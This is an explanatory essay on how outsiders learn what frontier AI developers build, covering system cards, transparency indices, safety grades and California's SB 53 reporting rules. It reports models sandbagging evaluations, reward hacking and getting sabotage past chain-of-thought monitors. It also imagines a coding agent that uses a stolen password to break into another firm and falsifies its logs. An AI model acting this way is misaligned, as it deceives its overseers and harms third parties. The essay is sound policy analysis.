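# Is frontier AI development monitored broadly enough, and how would anyone know?

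## What is there to monitor, and who needs to see it?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model can write text, produce code or operate other software. Outside monitoring means that people outside a company find out what it is building and how it manages the risks. These people include regulators, government testers, academics, journalists, customers and rival firms, and they get most of their information from the companies themselves.

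According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models, and know especially little about models that companies use only in-house. How much that matters depends on what there is to see, which this section explains by following one imaginary model through its life cycle.

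### The life of one model

To build a new flagship model, a developer first collects and cleans training data, much of it from the internet. Outsiders might care even at this stage, because the company is deciding how to treat copyrighted works and personal information, and whether to remove material that would help someone make a weapon.

Pre-training comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months while the model picks up general knowledge. Computing power is what to monitor at this stage, because it is physical. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need roughly 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run afterwards. The finished weights are a file, and those of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model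 is therefore most conspicuous during training. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but the difference in hardware between training and running a model does not depend on that aim.

Unfortunately, this is also when not even the developer knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Computing power is a loose guide to capability, and it gets looser as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. That range is so wide that an outsider who knows the exact size of a training run still needs to find out what the resulting model can do.

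Post-training turns the raw model into something usable. The developer trains it further on chosen examples, rewards the outputs it wants, and tests it between rounds until the results are good enough. Most of what a safety-minded outsider wants to know is determined at this stage: what the model can do (find holes in software, coach a novice through a biology protocol), which safeguards stop people from getting it to do so, and how hard the testers tried. The testers' effort is easy to overlook, but a score is weak evidence unless the conditions of the test are known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

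Next, employees usually start using the model. This is called internal deployment, which means use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that employees get access weeks or months before the public. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

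The in-house version can also differ a lot from the eventual product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. A model with those permissions can help to build the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's model, Claude, is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment affects everything the public later sees, because what a company does with its best model today shapes what it can release and how soon. The model's share in building its successor may be the most informative fact for anyone who wants early warning of a jump in capability, but almost no evidence of it is visible outside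 the company.

"Monitoring" here covers two different activities. In agent monitoring, a company's software or staff check the actions of its AI agents and flag or stop bad behaviour. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks with little human help. In outside monitoring, people outside the company learn about what it is doing. A company can have either kind without the other. For example, it could check every action its agents take and tell nobody what it found. The need for both was already part of the debate by January 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It warned that agents used inside a company could sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company's computers, and that tests before release do not catch such misbehaviour.

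Finally, the developer wraps the model in a product, adds filters and usage rules, and releases it, which lets outsiders examine it. Kwon and Casper list the signals that follow a release: user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage, and scrutiny by competitors. None of these requires the company's help. The developer will often also publish a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. After release, outsiders care more about incidents, including near misses, and about updates that make earlier test results out of date. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall them. The stages overlap in practice, so the next model may well be in training while the public is still getting to know this one.

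### Being told, looking inside, watching from outside

An outsider can learn any of this in three ways: the company can disclose it, or the outsider can inspect the company or observe it without the company's help.

Disclosure covers system cards, blog posts, and reports that companies must file by law. A legal duty makes it riskier for a company to lie or keep quiet, which helps a lot, but the company still writes the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely work out from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. But disclosure takes little effort, and it can cover every stage of a model's life, including those that no outsider would know to ask about.

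In an inspection, someone from outside the company gets access to the model, the documents or the staff and forms their own judgement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states how far redactions affected its conclusions. Inspection goes deeper than other kinds of monitoring, but it tends to happen on the company's terms. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

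Observation doesn't require a company's permission, and its results are hard for the company to spin. A researcher can test the released product as a paying customer, and an analyst can estimate how many chips a company has. The physical side of AI is fairly easy to watch at present, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and states may refuse to open military data centres to anyone, as Barnett points out. Observation is also shallow. A chip count, for example, doesn't show whether the model running on those chips is good at designing malware.

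Employees who speak up fit none of these neatly. They are disclosing, but the company is not.

### Who needs which facts

In 2020 the main worry was that nobody could check AI companies' promises. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company followed them. It noted that airline passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology around an aircraft maker rather than the maker's publicity about safety. It proposed that AI developers make verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false and that people can weigh against evidence.

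The paper also describes how different people need to verify different things. A user wants to know whether a translation service really keeps documents private. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic without a company's computing budget wants to study large systems, and a developer wants to know whether its rivals are cutting corners. The paper proposed ten mechanisms to meet these needs, including third-party audits, incident sharing, audit trails that record how safety-critical systems were developed and deployed, and precise accounting of the computing power a project uses. OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, published a summary and said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

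But a scheme that verifies companies' claims can't cover a model that a company has never mentioned. Brundage and his co-authors conceded that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, mainly because some important claims are hard to check and because someone still has to align companies' incentives with the public interest. Unmentioned models are a further problem, which has grown with internal deployment.

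Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, came at the matter from the other end. They asked what a developer should report whether or not it has made any claim, and to whom, and sorted the answer into three groups:

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, training methods, computing power, data, present and expected uses | Government only |
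| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, internal review, including occasions when these failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

Under this plan, an incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and training methods. To prevent free-riding, other developers would receive information only if they contributed some. Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between the first group and the others is blurry. For example, a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safety measure but often also a commercial advantage. They offer worked examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity instead of a precise definition.

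The general public is not among the recipients, though there is a good argument that it should be. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes two researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who hold that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built". Voters cannot ask for a rule about AI systems that design other AI systems if they have never heard that such systems exist. The public mostly needs conclusions, reports of incidents, and a fair picture of how fast AI development is moving. It has little use for model architecture, and most readers could not interpret raw test data.

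A regulator needs more information, and needs it sooner, because it may have to act before release. It also needs the means to use that information, and Kolt and colleagues call for secure storage, technical competence, legal authority and independence. A government office with none of these could only store the information, and would be an attractive target for theft.

The third kind of recipient is the third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both company and government that tests models or reviews safety practices. Under a confidentiality agreement, its staff can in principle see information that would be unwise to publish or even to file with an agency. They cannot order anyone to act, so their value lies in giving others a judgement they can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes full reports for a company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator, with summarised or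 redacted versions for everyone else, and grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. For models in internal use, about which outsiders have the least information, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides disclosures between public documents and private reports to regulators.

### Why companies keep secrets

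Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rival who learned the training methods could save much of that. Security is a stronger reason. A precise account of how a safeguard works can help people break it, and developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Incident records may also contain what customers typed, which they did not agree to let regulators or researchers read. Even the companies' critics accept much of this. In 2020, Brundage and his co-authors called developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse "justifiable".

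Competitive pressure can deter even a company that would rather share information. If only one developer reports its near misses, it looks more dangerous than rivals that report nothing, and it may give material to people who want to sue it. Sharing plans with those rivals so that none is at a disadvantage can raise antitrust concerns. Kolt and colleagues add that if the law requires companies to hand over safety test results, some may test less rigorously so that they have less to hand over. That objection deserves more attention than trade secrecy, because keeping the results confidential would not address it. They suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith and penalties for those that misreport. They also suggest anonymised reports for some recipients, though they concede that readers could sometimes guess the developer from the tests it ran.

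Most of the other reasons count heavily against publication and sharing with competitors, but much less against showing a regulator or an evaluator bound to confidentiality, provided they can keep a secret. Other industries have secrets too, and Kwon and Casper observe that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must give the regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing, long before the drug is sold. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI, because AI testing lacks the settled methods of drug trials. Each new recipient is also one more place from which sensitive material could leak, which is a real drawback when the material is a model's weights and no one can confirm that every copy is gone.

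Outsiders cannot tell whether a deletion protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassment, because that requires someone who has read the document both with and without the deleted text.

### Five questions for any channel

System cards, reporting laws, government tests, audits, chip counts and whistleblowers differ so much that they are hard to compare directly. It helps to ask the same questions about each.

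1. Which developers does it reach? A voluntary scheme reaches volunteers, and a law reaches companies above its threshold and within its territory. New companies can arrive at the frontier at any time.
2. Which stages does it reach? A test a week before release comes too late for anything that went wrong in training or internal deployment.
3. What information does it carry? Computing power, capabilities, safeguards, incidents and a model's part in building its successor are separate facts, and a channel may be excellent for one and useless for the rest.
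4. Who receives the information, and can they act on it or pass it on?
5. Who checks it? A check on accuracy asks whether each statement is true. Completeness is another matter, since every sentence in a company's disclosure can be true while the most capable model in the building goes unmentioned.

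## What do AI companies publish about themselves?

Most of what developers disclose about safety is in their safety policies, system cards and risk reports. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish some of this, but the companies mostly decide what to include.

### Policies, cards and risk reports

A safety policy is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself in advance. It typically lists capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, sets thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and describes the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches them. For example, OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even while only employees were using it.

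Companies revise these policies when they see fit. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Some developers have no full policy. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, advised Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish one.

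AI companies publish system cards when they release models, and the cards vary widely in length and contents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards, complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card was "stingy" next to the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, for the ability to automate AI research, and for misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. A card can also cover more than one product, as Anthropic's September card did for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards.

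A risk report is supposed to bring together what a company's models could do, what the company does about it, and how much danger remains. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. It has also written narrower reports on single models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the danger that the model might deliberately undermine the people using it, and presents the argument as numbered claims. One claim concerns what to expect of the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. Another is that Anthropic's tests found no dangerous, coherent goals, and a third is that the model could not have undermined those tests. This format is good for outsiders because a sceptic can see which claim the conclusion depends on most and challenge it.

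### Sorting the claims in one system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the system card in seven main claims. OpenAI has released newer versions of Astra since, but the overview is still a fair example of what a leading developer tells the public at a launch.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

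| OpenAI's claim about Astra | What an outsider could check | What rests on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| It has reached the Critical level in cyber capability, and OpenAI has strengthened its protections | Whether the public version refuses to help with attacks | What the model can do with safeguards off; encryption and isolation inside the company |
| It resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack both products and compare | The published refusal rates |
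| It is better aligned than Sol | Its behaviour in tests that outsiders design | That it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| OpenAI checks all external use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour | Almost nothing | That the checks run, and what they catch |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's | Very little | The finding and its size |
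| It resists prompt injection better and takes fewer destructive actions | Plant instructions and watch what it does | The exact rates |
| It responds more safely in high-risk conversations and to users under 18 | Hold similar conversations with it | Scores on prompts taken from real use |

An outsider can often check the direction of a claim about the product, but can rarely reproduce the number. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters included in the product that customers pay for. It also built some of its hardest tests from real users' conversations, which it can hardly publish. These are sensible choices for measuring a model, but they prevent outsiders from rerunning the tests.

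Prompt injection is the easiest of the seven to check. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 to about 2 per thousand attempts. It also brought in Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks on AI systems, for a separate round of testing.

Gray Swan now also publishes its own ratings, which it funds itself. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports some results for reward hacking, which is exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A difference that large is useful to anyone choosing a model, though Gray Swan also does joint work with developers, so it isn't entirely independent of the industry. Artificial Analysis' *Toward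 a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced another rating that needs no internal access. It combines four public tests with a new adversarial one to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Testing a product cannot settle the claims about what happens inside OpenAI, but reading them carefully can reveal a lot. OpenAI monitors its agents by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI also concedes that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Anyone with the document can therefore see that the fifth claim undercuts the reassurance in the fourth.

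The fifth claim is also the most believable of the seven, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. OpenAI adds that the evasion happened mostly under instruction, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Those additions favor the product, so they warrant the usual skepticism about a company's claims for what it sells.

Some parts of the card contain so little detail that the omissions are obvious. On training data, it states little more than that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information.

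Cards also change after publication. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests could not show, and removed a chart comparing models because it had caused confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training problems of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when the training data also included the public test problems. The published scores came from a separate set of problems that the model had not been trained on, so the mistake did not invalidate them. But outsiders have no straightforward way to inspect training data, so the correction had to come from the company. Errors like these are a reason to have outsiders check the cards, even if the companies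 are honest.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they made public about one flagship model each. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a very large amount of data, so the index covers more than frontier developers.

The researchers score each company out of 100 against a list of indicators. The indicators cover 15 areas in three broad groups: what goes into the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself; and what happens after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

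IBM scored 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The image company Midjourney and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce those risks.

The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the researchers added new indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Tougher indicators and lower-scoring companies would reduce the average even if no company had become more secretive, so the scores are stronger evidence that transparency is low than that it has declined.

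Companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed almost nothing about environmental impact. The type of customer seems to affect how much a company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing power and other inputs. A bank or a hospital can demand answers before signing a contract, which is harder for someone using a free chatbot.

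Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek and Meta released their models' weights and still scored poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

The index is useful but a poor fit for outside monitoring of frontier development. Many of its points have little to do with catastrophic risk, and a company could earn them while handling a dangerous model very carelessly. The models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, are now several generations old. It scores a flagship model that the company has already released, so it doesn't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

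### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute grades safety practice more directly. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades.

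| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

The institute acknowledges the main weakness, which is that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little about safety from one that does a fair amount but doesn't disclose it, so a company's grade depends partly on how well it documents its work.

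NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models. The complaint has some merit, since Mistral publishes models for others to download and modify, but it hardly explains why the company ignored the survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions customers that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

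A better objection concerns the list of indicators. Under information sharing, the institute counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could publish everything it knows and still disagree with that call. These are only two of the ten indicators in that domain, and the experts were free to give them little weight, so they probably do not determine the ranking. But it makes sense to read the grades as the judgement of experts who take extreme risks seriously and who worked from what the companies chose to show.

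Anthropic earned the top grade for information sharing here but only a middling score in the transparency index. The two assessments cover different things, and a company can be open about dangerous capabilities while saying little about its training data.

### Fewer promises, more reports

Many readers took earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise that the company would stop, even alone, if it could not make its next model safe enough. Version 3.0 withdrew that promise and put more emphasis on reporting. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes its goals and plans for safeguards. The policy also has sections on redactions and external review. In April, Anthropic strengthened the section on external review. Version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside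 reviews and approve the reviewers.

The regular schedule is an improvement. A company publishes a system card only when it releases something, so a model it does not release may never get one. A report due every few months gives the company regular occasions to discuss such models.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting defends the change, arguing that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work and that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and that flexibility is now the policy's basic design principle. Both can be right, but the change makes outside monitoring harder. An outsider can often tell when a company breaks a simple rule, but judging whether a long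 risk report justifies its conclusion takes expertise, time and usually more information than the company has published.

Anthropic also has some discretion over when a new analysis is due. It wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8, saying that the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's reassurance sometimes "outruns the evidence", partly because the model may have noticed that it was being tested, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Two months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already judged very low. Such comparisons save effort and are often reasonable, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one, and Anthropic decides whether the two are similar enough.

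### Can a public record make up for omissions?

The basic objection to all this material is that readers cannot tell from a company's own report what it left out, whether a bad test result or a whole model. Even an honest report may be incomplete, since employees can report only what they have noticed.

Supporters of publication can answer that a public claim creates a record, and that people can hold the company to it later. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first misquoted a commitment from the previous card as applying to "all future models" above a certain level of capability, when the original had covered "all future frontier models". Anthropic restored the missing word on 10 February. Whether the commitment covers a smaller model could depend on that word, and anyone can compare the two cards to see what Anthropic promised.

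The weakened pledges to pause are a bigger example. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could accuse Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI of loosening their commitments because all four had published the original versions. But the companies faced little beyond some criticism and a poor grade, and Anthropic still ranked first. The reviewers also found that several policies lack measurable thresholds, which makes a breach hard to prove.

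Asking every company the same questions exposes some omissions. If a researcher sends a questionnaire to 13 companies and one leaves an answer blank, readers can see what is missing. Questionnaires can also prompt new disclosures. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies disclosed information on an average of about 17 indicators that they had not made public before. But a questionnaire covers only what somebody thought to ask, and it doesn't show whether the answers are true.

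A public record therefore helps critics catch contradictions and broken promises, but it is nearly useless on subjects a company has never raised. It also exposes the companies that say the most to the most criticism. Critics can search years of Anthropic's published commitments, but they can't accuse a developer with no safety policy of weakening one. The main penalty for silence is a bad grade, and xAI skipped this edition of the survey after answering every previous one.

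## What must developers report under US law?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main reporting duties for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report certain incidents and the risks of internal deployment confidentially to the state.

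SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That bill would have required yearly outside audits of leading companies and a way to shut their models down, and SB 53 requires neither. Supporters of SB 53 value it mainly as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. (One of the report's writers now works for the state agency that receives the confidential reports, and another works at Anthropic.) So far, SB 53 does much more to support companies' own risk management and disclosure than to help government verify their claims.

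### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning. That many operations would take just under four months on 10,000 chips that each sustain a thousand trillion operations per second. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

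Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models, and the state would require little of it beyond reporting incidents and being honest about catastrophic risk. If it released the model, it would also have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

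The computing threshold will also go out of date, since better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. The legislature anticipated this and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Outsiders now often have to rely on the company's word or on estimates of its computing power.

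### What companies must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for the kind of safety policy that most leading companies already had. The framework must explain how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use.

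The subject of all this is catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
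- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A company that never considers fraud, discrimination or the effects of chatbots on children can therefore comply fully.

The law doesn't set the danger thresholds or the safeguards. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must then follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to. This makes a promise in a framework much more valuable to outsiders than the same promise in a blog post, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company can weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish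 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report each time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. It could still matter a great deal for a company that would otherwise publish nothing.

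Developers need a transparency report only for models they "deploy", which means making them available to a third party. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A model that only employees and testers use therefore needs no report, however capable it is and however long the company keeps it in-house.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. Readers can't judge whether a redaction was justified, but the original is kept for comparison if the state later investigates.

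### What only the state receives

Developers must send two kinds of report, neither for publication, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. The public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public.

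The other kind of report covers internal deployment. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty covers only assessments that the company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, share Kolt and colleagues' worry that such duties can discourage rigorous testing, and recommend minimum requirements for assessments. SB 53 sets no such minimum, but it reduces the problem somewhat by requiring the company to publish a framework that explains how it assesses these risks, and to follow it.

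According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public can now submit reports through a secure portal. The public can see little of what happens next, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may pass incident reports on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The provision allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries, although they may contain the earliest warning of a dangerous model. Arnold and Llerena find such limits puzzling, since the federal government is better placed than a state to act on a threat to national security.

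From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few frontier developers, even a bland description of an incident could identify the company, so officials may feel they have to cut a lot. The law doesn't require a similar report on the internal-use summaries. The public can therefore count on seeing only some anonymous information about incidents, possibly a year or more after they happened.

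### How the state enforces the law

A large frontier developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company the penalty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

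The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This could be its most useful provision for readers of system cards, because it covers voluntary statements too. But enforcing it depends on someone discovering that a statement is false. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the text of the law supports this objection. SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections or audits, and Cal OES must review incident reports but doesn't have to check the facts in them.

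### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model, trained well above the computing threshold, as a coding agent inside the company. The agent needs test data for a task. It finds a stolen password, breaks into another firm's servers and copies the data. The other firm spends $2 million on the clean-up, and nobody is hurt.

The incident rules cover frontier models whether or not anyone outside the developer has access, so they apply to this unreleased model. The developer must report the break-in if it fits any of four clauses.

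Clause one covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the theft or modification of those weights, if this results in death or bodily injury. Our agent took test data, so the clause does not apply. It would not apply even if the agent had stolen a rival's most advanced model, since nobody was injured. Oddly, SB 53's whistleblower section has its own version of this clause that, unlike the version for company reports, also counts damage to property.

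Clause two covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agent carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. But the damage was $2 million, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. A fall in the victim's share price would not count towards that threshold, because the law excludes lost equity value. The developer therefore does not have to report under this clause either.

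Clause three covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so the clause does not apply, whether or not the developer lost control of the agent.

Clause four is the only one that does not require harm. It applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Using a stolen password doesn't count, because it deceives the other firm rather than the developer. If the agent worked in plain view of its developer's monitoring, the clause doesn't apply, and the company can lawfully keep the incident to itself.

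Now suppose that the agent also falsified its activity logs so that its developer would not notice. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. The duty to report then depends on whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into companies and falsifies its logs seems to me a fairly clear example, but the developer would decide first, and its lawyers could reply that one small theft falls far short of a billion dollars in damage.

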